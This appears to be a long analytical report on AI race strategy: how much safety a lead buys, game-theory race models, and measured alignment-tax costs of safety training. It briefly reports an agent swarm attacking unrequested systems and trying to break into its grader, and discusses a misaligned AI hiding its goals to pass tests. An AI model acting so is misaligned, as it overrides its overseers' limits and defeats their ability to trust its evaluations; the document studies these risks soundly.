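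Writers don't always use the same letter for the same plan. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh calls Plan B "burn the lead". The US government builds a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging projects that won't cooperate, and then uses it for alignment research done by AI. Marsh's Plan C is a race between companies in which somewhat concerned leaders gather as much computing power as they can, so that they have time for alignment later. In Kokotajlo's account of *AI 2040*, "burn the lead" is Plan C. The United States regulates its companies, but only as much as it can without letting China win, which limits the total delay to a few months.

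A company that slows down by itself has to worry first about other American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months behind. If the government slows all of them equally, the nearest competitor is Chinese, and Amodei estimates that the lead could then be 6 to 12 months. A rule that covers every American developer can therefore lengthen the usable lead without any technical advance.

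Such a rule might also use up the lead more slowly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If Chinese developers moved at half their usual speed during a six-month American pause, the pause would use up about three months of the lead. If they had more ideas of their own than Kokotajlo thinks, it would use up closer to six.

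Plan A in *AI 2040* does not depend on anyone having a lead. Both countries ban using AI to rapidly improve AI, and they let other companies and countries catch up. Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim of having companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely" instead of racing in secret. Bostrom feared that publishing research would take away the leader's chance to slow down for safety. In Plan A, the agreement gives developers that chance, and publication helps each country check that the other is keeping its word.

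The scenario proposes using the decade to work up to superintelligence in stages. Developers first build strong controls, with AI systems that monitor one another and teams that keep trying to defeat the safeguards. They then try to create honest, cooperative systems about as able as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment to design successors that people can understand or even prove to be safe. If the problem is still unsolved after the decade, the pause can continue.

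Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, a risk he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt's estimate is 7 per cent, but it covers only an AI takeover, while Kokotajlo's may include disasters such as war. The scenario puts the chance that governments will adopt anything like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

Plan A also creates a danger that a short delay would not. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal holds back software while the world's supply of computing keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2040, developers would resume the race with about 10,000 times as much computing, and capability could rise much faster than if nobody had paused. In response, the AI Futures Project proposes making the new computing easy to destroy,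 for instance by giving each country a kill switch for the other's data centres, though this would work only if the switches survived the crisis that ended the deal.

Others would prefer to restrict computing power. One commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement, who helped produce the scenario, thinks that limiting the supply of chips could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years without having to stop progress in algorithms.

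| Proposal | Time available | What the time pays for | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2017 | No estimate; example of six months' work | Adding controls, or running a slower safe system | No estimate |
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan A | About 10 years, by international agreement | Extensive safety work and a slow takeoff | 7 per cent takeover |
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan C | 2 to 9 months, held by one company | A quick handoff to AI | About 20 per cent takeover with three months |
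| Marsh, 2025, Plan B | At least a year, held by the United States | Alignment research done by AI | At least double that of an international deal |
| *AI 2027*, 2025, slowdown ending | Months | Rebuilding on systems that people can monitor | People survive, but a few hold power |
| Kokotajlo, 2026, Plan C | A few months, held by the United States | Modest regulation | No estimate |
| Kokotajlo, 2026, Plan A | About 10 years, by international agreement | Aligning expert-level AI, then using it for research | About 15 per cent catastrophe |

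### How much time is enough?

The plans that rely on a lead provide at most three years, and the ones that rely on a single company provide less than one. Whether this is enough depends on how hard alignment is, which people who work on it disagree about.

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because researchers can now learn so much from AI models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Learning about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

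Amodei had in mind a recent failure in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading its work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He argues that models can now fail in ways that researchers can study, but that they can't yet do catastrophic damage, and he wants to make this period last longer.

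Lifland replied to Amodei's second essay in December. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and he doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the help they hope to get from AI. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than the time they need, he concludes that the extra time probably has to come from an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

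Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different targets. If the risk of takeover were 40 per cent, which is Greenblatt's overall estimate, cutting it to 15 per cent would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would not be very small. Amodei could be right that two years would be enough to reduce the risk greatly, and Lifland could be right that making it very small would take many more. Amodei did write in his November essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but he didn't say how long that would take. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so explicitly.

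Amodei wants companies to slow down together rather than have anyone use up a two-year lead. That way they would gain time without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. He and Lifland therefore agree that no single company's lead will give enough time for the safety work. They disagree about how long the work will take and what to do when China won't join. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

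Much of the disagreement about time is over how much researchers can learn from failures before one becomes catastrophic. Amodei's gold mine is valuable if later systems go wrong in ways similar to current ones. Greenblatt expects them to be so different that evidence from current models will be only a weak guide. Kokotajlo adds that a capable system might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Extra months of testing might then do little except make its developers more confident, because the system would keep passing their tests.

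Kokotajlo's second argument is that delays add up. Developers may change their basic approach several times on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs each time. If safety work required them to halt and redo something at each of four stages, and each halt took three months, they would need a year. A three-month lead might cover only the first halt. He also expects "safety taxes" at every stage, which he compares to the price of seat belts and airbags, and notes that a method that uses more computing can lengthen a training run.

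The best reason to think a short lead could be enough is that AI systems might do most of the research. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person does 25 years of thinking in three months, and a company could run a great many copies. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks people without AI help probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but a billion aligned AI researchers at that speed could plausibly do it in a few years. But those researchers would have to be aligned already. The company must work out how to trust the first of them before it can rely on their help, and AI can speed up this early work least.

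He also appeals to common sense, saying that most things take more than three months. This is his weakest argument, because no earlier field of research had workers who thought 100 times as fast as people.

Some writers think no lead would be long enough. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it doesn't matter who wins the race or how careful they are, because AI researchers don't know what they are doing and so have almost no chance of success.

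None of these figures comes from a calculation that others could check. There is no record of how long it takes to align a system more capable than people, so each writer has to judge from present models, other fields, or arguments about what could go wrong.

### Using a short lead to get more time

A developer or government can use a short lead to secure a longer delay, instead of using it to work on alignment. *The scramble* proposes an interim deal between countries that would gain about three months. The deal might place strict requirements on large data centres, to delay the training of a model capable of improving itself. Governments would at first check on one another with traditional, fairly crude methods, and would use the three months to prepare a lasting agreement. Three months is still a short time for diplomacy, but negotiators wouldn't have to solve alignment in that time.

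Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of when this would be worth it. Suppose that a company can spend three months on safety research and leave a 20 per cent risk of takeover, or spend them all on seeking an agreement. Success reduces the risk to 7 per cent, while failure leaves it at 75 per cent because nobody has done any safety work. If the chance of success is p, seeking the agreement is safer when

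7p + 75(1 − p) < 20,

which requires p to be above about 81 per cent. If the company's researchers kept working during the talks, so that failure left a risk of only 30 per cent, the chance of success would need to be above about 43 per cent. Since diplomats and alignment researchers are mostly different people, the second case is more realistic. Even 43 per cent is well above the 5 to 20 per cent that the AI Futures Project gives for anything like Plan A, though that estimate includes the possibility that nobody seriously tries.

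A bigger lead doesn't necessarily make an agreement more likely. Marsh notes that a country that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to want a deal, while the country in front may decide it doesn't need one. He also expects a deal to become harder to verify with each year of delay, as China makes more of its own chips and the amount of computing power to track down grows. This conflicts with the timing in Plan C, which saves the lead until AI systems can do the most safety research. By then each month of the lead would be more useful to alignment researchers, but the negotiators' job would be harder.

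## How much safety does a lead buy in models of a race?

The plans for using a lead rest on their writers' judgement of what a few months would achieve. Game theory offers a way to calculate part of the answer, because it accounts for the rival's reactions. A leader that takes too many precautions gives its rival a reason to overtake, so the leader needs to know how careful it can be before that happens. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this problem, which many later papers extend or dispute.

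### How the rival limits the leader's safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

A team values winning safely at 1, a rival winning safely at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, which is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

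Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and has chosen a safety level s. To get the higher score, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − D. It will go only just below, because any further cut adds risk and gains nothing. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − D to the follower. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s, and the follower gets (1 − e)s on average. So it overtakes only if

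s − D > (1 − e)s, which is to say s > D/e.

The leader can keep first place with any safety level up to D/e. A lower level would only add risk, so the leader chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the highest level is 0.6. The follower could then overtake with a safety level of just under 0.3, but it has no reason to, because staying behind already gives it an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower would overtake with a safety level of just under 0.5, because that would give it a higher expected payoff than the 0.4 from staying behind.

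| Lead | Safety at e = 1 | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

How much safety a lead provides therefore depends on how much the follower minds losing. Halving the follower's enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

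Enmity can also fall when a team's opinion of its rival stays the same, because e is the team's loss if the rival wins divided by its loss if there is a disaster. Suppose the follower values its own win at 1, the leader's win at 0 and a disaster at −4. It loses 1 if the leader wins and 5 if there is a disaster, so e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Persuading a rival that a disaster would be very bad can therefore reduce the lead needed for complete safety.

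*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its analysis, a catastrophe would harm every side equally, so that harm cancels out of each side's decision and leaves only the fear of coming second. But this holds only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower can overtake the leader only by building a less safe system, so its fear of disaster does hold it back.

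The lead in this model, D, is a difference in score, so a lead in months has to be converted first. If complete safety takes T extra months and the leader is L months ahead, then D = L/T, and the lead is long enough for complete safety when L is at least eT. Comparing L directly with T is right when e = 1 and the rival would drop every precaution before accepting second place. A shorter lead is enough against a less hostile rival. If complete safety takes six extra months, a three-month lead allows a safety level of 0.5 at e = 1 and complete safety at e = 0.5.

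The rule is also somewhat optimistic, because it gives the most safety the leader can get. The leader can count on that much only if it chooses first and the follower then responds. If both choose at the same time, they can end up with a worse outcome that neither can improve by changing only its own choice. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the follower might drop all its precautions. The leader then can't choose a safety level above 0.3 without losing, although it could have chosen 0.6 if the follower had kept some precautions.

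### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. Adding teams therefore usually raises the risk, because the winner has a smaller lead and can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

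When each team knows only its own capability, however, adding teams can make disaster less likely. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a winner that has beaten many others is less likely to be weak. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues' more surprising finding is that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

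| Teams, μ and e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nobody's capability can improve its odds only a little by cutting safety a little, and it has to accept the extra risk if it wins. When two teams know they are almost level, a tiny cut can decide the race, so each undercuts the other until very little safety is left. A leader who learns that the gap is wide can relax, but on average this doesn't make up for the close races. The last row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues found. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race is safer if every team knows every team's capability than if each knows only its own.

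The danger from public information comes largely from assuming that the slightest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that a small lead raises the odds of winning by a small amount. It finds that public information is then less risky than private information, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that small leads in performance make a big difference to who wins. Real AI races look fairly noisy, since a company with slightly more computing power can lose to one with a better idea. The original result is therefore a weak argument for keeping capabilities secret.

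In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, the loser can also cause a disaster, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's risk. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, which weakens the case for relying on a lead.

### Cheaper computing and the alignment tax

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's capability is fixed before the race starts. Real developers have to buy capability, mostly as computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price of computing power changes. Their "safety tax", an idea they take from Christiano's talk, is the same thing as the alignment tax.

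Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance p = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B describe how productive the developer is, and α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with computing. The important parameter, θ, sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so the leader can lose. Safety is the odds against that developer causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of no disaster.

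If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α = β = 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing. If θ is also 0.5, the doubling improves the odds of no disaster from 4 to about 4.8, which raises the chance of no disaster from 80 to 83 per cent. If θ is 2, the same doubling lowers the odds to about 2.8 and the chance to 74 per cent.

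Developers can change how they divide their computing when its price changes. Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer to allow for this, and found the same threshold for identical developers. Cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. A tax on chips would therefore make the race safer if advanced systems are much harder to align than present ones, and less safe if they are only slightly harder.

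Nobody knows θ for the systems that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get bigger, which suggests that θ is low. But that finding concerns chatbots whose answers people could judge, so it is weak evidence about systems that could deceive their judges.

The same model can show the effect of subsidising one developer's computing to give it a lead. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can make disaster more likely than no subsidy. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a developer slightly behind may find it worthwhile to sacrifice safety to catch up.

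This contradicts the D/e rule, under which even a tiny lead adds a little safety. The results differ partly because either developer can cause the disaster in the main version of Jensen's model, so the follower's cuts to safety count against the leader's gain. If that assumption is more realistic, a lead of a few weeks could be worse than none.

The benefit of a huge lead is also less certain than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize for winning is the same however capable the winning system is. A company that wants more capability than it needs to win, perhaps because it can then charge customers more, would use part of its lead for that instead of for safety.

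Helping the more careful developer isn't always wise either, because its competitor may respond by cutting more safety than the careful developer adds. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is the better choice if its competitor thinks safety is extremely easy. If the two disagree less about how easy safety is, the better choice depends on the details. People who want a responsible company to lead could therefore make its rivals more reckless by giving it modest help. Jensen and colleagues found these results by testing many combinations of numbers, and they don't claim to have proved them.

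### When safety research pays for speed

Making safety easier to achieve seems like a better plan than changing the price of computing, and it is what Christiano meant by reducing the tax. But developers might use a new safety method to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk, much as some drivers go faster when they have seat belts. Economists call this risk compensation.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which competition can use up the entire benefit of a safety discovery. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every company about it. Each company could then build the system it had already planned more safely, or build a more powerful one to improve its chance of winning.

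In a simple example, two identical companies choose how powerful to make their systems, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. Every unit of performance adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster. Each company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise. The only stable outcome is for both to choose 3⅓ units, which gives a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If researchers cut the danger to 5 points a unit, both companies double their performance to 6⅔ units, and the chance of disaster stays at 33 per cent.

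The result changes if companies' performance has a limit. If nobody could build anything above 4 units, companies would stop there after the breakthrough, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies are reckless. Reckless companies already build the most powerful systems they can, so they can't respond to a safety improvement by raising performance further, as companies that were holding back for fear of an accident can.

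The D/e model implies the opposite. If a breakthrough halves the capability a team must give up for each unit of safety, the leader can get twice as much safety from the same lead. Capability is fixed in that model, so a team can only use the improvement for safety. Real developers can choose what to build next, which makes some risk compensation likely. But they don't seem to be holding back much now, so the effect may be small at first and grow if companies begin to delay systems because of the danger.

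In some versions of these models, a safety breakthrough raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, because it requires the new method to work equally well at every level of performance and the winner to be decided by a particular formula. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also find that risk compensation can reduce or reverse the benefit of safer technology, but only when competitors aren't already using the riskiest kind.

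### Races that last more than one round

Most of these models have only one round, in which each developer makes its choice and somebody wins. A real leader can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. Recent models that include this option show that a lead may let the leader get its rival to show restraint, as well as take precautions of its own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from stopping completely to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full speed. When the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

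In one example, the leader is exactly level with safety research, which advances at half of full speed. The follower is slightly behind and racing. The leader can keep racing, or slow to the safe pace and let the follower catch up.

| What the leader does | What the follower does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows down, then races again | Keeps racing | 0.340 |
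| Slows down and keeps to the safe pace | Also keeps to the safe pace | 0.370 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the values in the first two rows, and their formulas give the third. Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the rival will then slow down too, but it is a mistake if the rival will race anyway, because the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety.

Whether racing or restraint can last depends on how dangerous racing is. When racing carries little risk, the companies can't sustain restraint. When the risk is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so all-out racing isn't stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, as in Carlsmith's game between two countries. With the numbers in the example, racing is the only possibility when the effective risk rate is below 0.5, and it stops being stable above 1. The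 example uses a rate of 0.9, so the companies could still end up racing even though it is quite dangerous.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If safety research halves a company's speed and a company can hide its progress for six months, it can skip that research in secret and gain a three-month lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could reveal their internal progress through outside evaluators such as METR, a group that tests frontier models. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which seems to conflict with this suggestion, applies to a one-round race, where learning that a rival is close can only change how many corners a company cuts. In a longer race, knowing a rival's progress also lets a company promise to slow down for as long as the rival does, and check that the rival is still going slowly.

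Information can also make a longer race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can't restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, but if the news arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news usually helps, though it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. If the companies have little trust that their rival is rational, every possible outcome is a race to disaster.

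Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the value of slowing down together. In its main case, with three laboratories competing, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4 per cent. If the laboratories kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, the chance would fall only to 54 per cent.

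Time has such a large effect in this model partly because Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing, so safety knowledge keeps growing while capability development is paused. The starting figures for the length of takeoff and the risk are also judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the results show what follows if those judgements are right.

Gan calculates that if a laboratory halves the share of its computing that goes to capability research, takeoff lasts about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the laboratory's stock of computing doubles every six months, so it has far more for the later research. A lead of just over four months would therefore be enough to make this cut and stay ahead. But rivals would only partly match the slowdown, so one laboratory's restraint would reduce the total risk much less than a rule that applied to all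 of them.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about leading by example. If one company makes a believable commitment to slow down, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) summary of their work. They also find that adding companies shifts resources from safety to speed, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect them from a rival's disaster.

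A lead can make the follower more dangerous, even when the leader uses it for safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In its "Subversion" case, the leading country is far enough ahead to pause, but the other sees the pause as its only chance and races. Stafford and his co-authors similarly find that a highly hostile country close behind the leader will gamble on unsafe technology, and that the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

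*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence that people behave this way. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all pushed them towards unsafe development, so a taste for risk alone couldn't explain their behaviour. A game with volunteers can't show how a company's board would act, but this one suggests that being behind itself makes people more reckless.

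### What if precautions don't all work alike?

Armstrong and colleagues use a single number for both the effort a team puts into safety and the safety that results, so half the effort gives half the safety. With real precautions, safety may not be proportional to effort.

This matters a great deal for what a lead buys. Suppose the lead is still 0.3, but safety is now the square root of effort, so that early precautions do the most. Alternatively, suppose safety is the square of effort, so that the last precautions do the most. The same reasoning about when the follower overtakes gives these results:

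| How effort turns into safety | Leader's safety at e = 1 | Leader's safety at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early precautions do the most | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| All precautions count equally | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Late precautions do the most | 0.09 | 1 |

When late precautions matter most, the leader's safety depends on how hostile the rival is. A very hostile follower forces the leader to stop taking precautions early, which leaves almost no protection. A moderately hostile follower doesn't overtake even a completely safe leader, because cutting 0.3 of the safety effort would halve its own safety. When early precautions matter most, a short lead gives the leader a reasonable amount of safety against either kind of rival. Yudkowsky and Soares's view of alignment, in which one remaining fault can be fatal, is closer to the case where late precautions matter most.

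In the models, every precaution also sets a developer back, although in practice some may not, and some may even help. Jensen and colleagues do allow for this by letting θ be low or negative. Their example is a self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was safe, so a company must invest in safety to sell its cars. A developer can take such precautions without a lead, and its rivals have their own reasons to take them. If much of alignment turns out to be like that, the D/e rule applies only to the rest, and a developer could be much safer than the rule predicts.

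## How large are the safety costs that have been measured?

The race models require a figure for the cost of safety, which researchers have measured for many methods and AI models. The results range from a small gain in performance to the loss of two-thirds of a model's reasoning score. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers did the safety training and what they counted as a cost.

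### The first measurements

One of the earliest tests used a prompt and no further training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021) put about 4,600 words of text before each question, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They tested this on Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training).

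On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the text, apparently because it confused them, while the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse, though this is hard to interpret because changing the format of the questions changed scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

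*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own. The company trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the kinds of answers the contractors ranked highly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost points on several standard tests. Also training it on some of its original pretraining text during the reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

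| Test, with no worked examples in the question | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that often need arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Judging whether a statement follows (RTE) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

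The repair recovered 16 of the 21 points lost on SQuADv2 but only 2 of the 14 lost on DROP. The repaired model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The remaining losses were smaller when each question came with a few worked examples. The repaired model then matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and was only 2 points behind on DROP.

With the amount of pretraining text that OpenAI chose, the repair doubled the training time for reinforcement learning. That stage still used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second.) These figures leave out the staff and the contractors. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, later made a rough guess in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3.

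Anthropic's results with human feedback looked better, at least for large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) averaged models' scores on seven tests. Small models scored much lower after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher on questions without worked examples and about the same on questions with them. The training also improved the programming ability of models that had already specialised in code. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

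Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model and still lost points. It lost points even on HellaSwag, a test both companies used, until OpenAI mixed in the pretraining text. The choice of tests probably matters too, since Anthropic's seven tests didn't include translation, where InstructGPT lost a lot.

The two companies also trained their models for different goals. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful and did not train it separately to be harmless, whereas Anthropic trained for both and found that they conflict. Anthropic built models to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A model trained mainly on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Larger models were better at learning from a mixture of both kinds of judgement.

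### Safety training and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, made it uncertain again whether safety training reduces a model's abilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with one of two sets of example answers. In DirectRefusal, each answer has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long. They then tested each version on 1,000 new harmful questions, and on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

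| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more performance than it had gained from learning to reason. With SafeChain, the model lost 7 points and still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time. Each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost performance. The AIME figures are unreliable because the test has only 30 questions, so a 10-point fall means three more wrong answers. But the model also lost points on both of the larger tests.

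Two other 32-billion-parameter models gave less regular results. With SafeChain, a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, so a loss of capability doesn't guarantee any improvement in safety.

Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. They suspected that safety data would do less damage if it resembled the model's own writing, because SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model and had barely hurt the DeepSeek model trained on it.

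Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the same model. They had the model reword the safety examples, discarded failed attempts, and trained it on the rest. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut its average on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the reworded ones cut it only to 48.7. The safety score was 99.5 with the original examples and 96.3 with the reworded ones. Most of the apparent trade-off between safety and reasoning therefore came from the wording of the examples. But the model still lost 9 points on reasoning, and it lost 14 to 16 when trained on reworded versions of two other safety datasets.

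A method from November 2026 comes closer to removing the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning problems together and adjust each training step so that the two don't conflict. A step changes every weight slightly. Let s be the list of changes that would most improve safety, and r the list that would most improve reasoning. If the product s·r is negative, the safety changes would make reasoning worse, and the method replaces s with

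s − (s·r / r·r) r.

For a model with only two weights, suppose r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2). Then s·r is −1, and the corrected safety change is (0, 2). The training removes the part of the change that hurts reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps and for reasoning problems like those in the training data.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and rose slightly for models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and it lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

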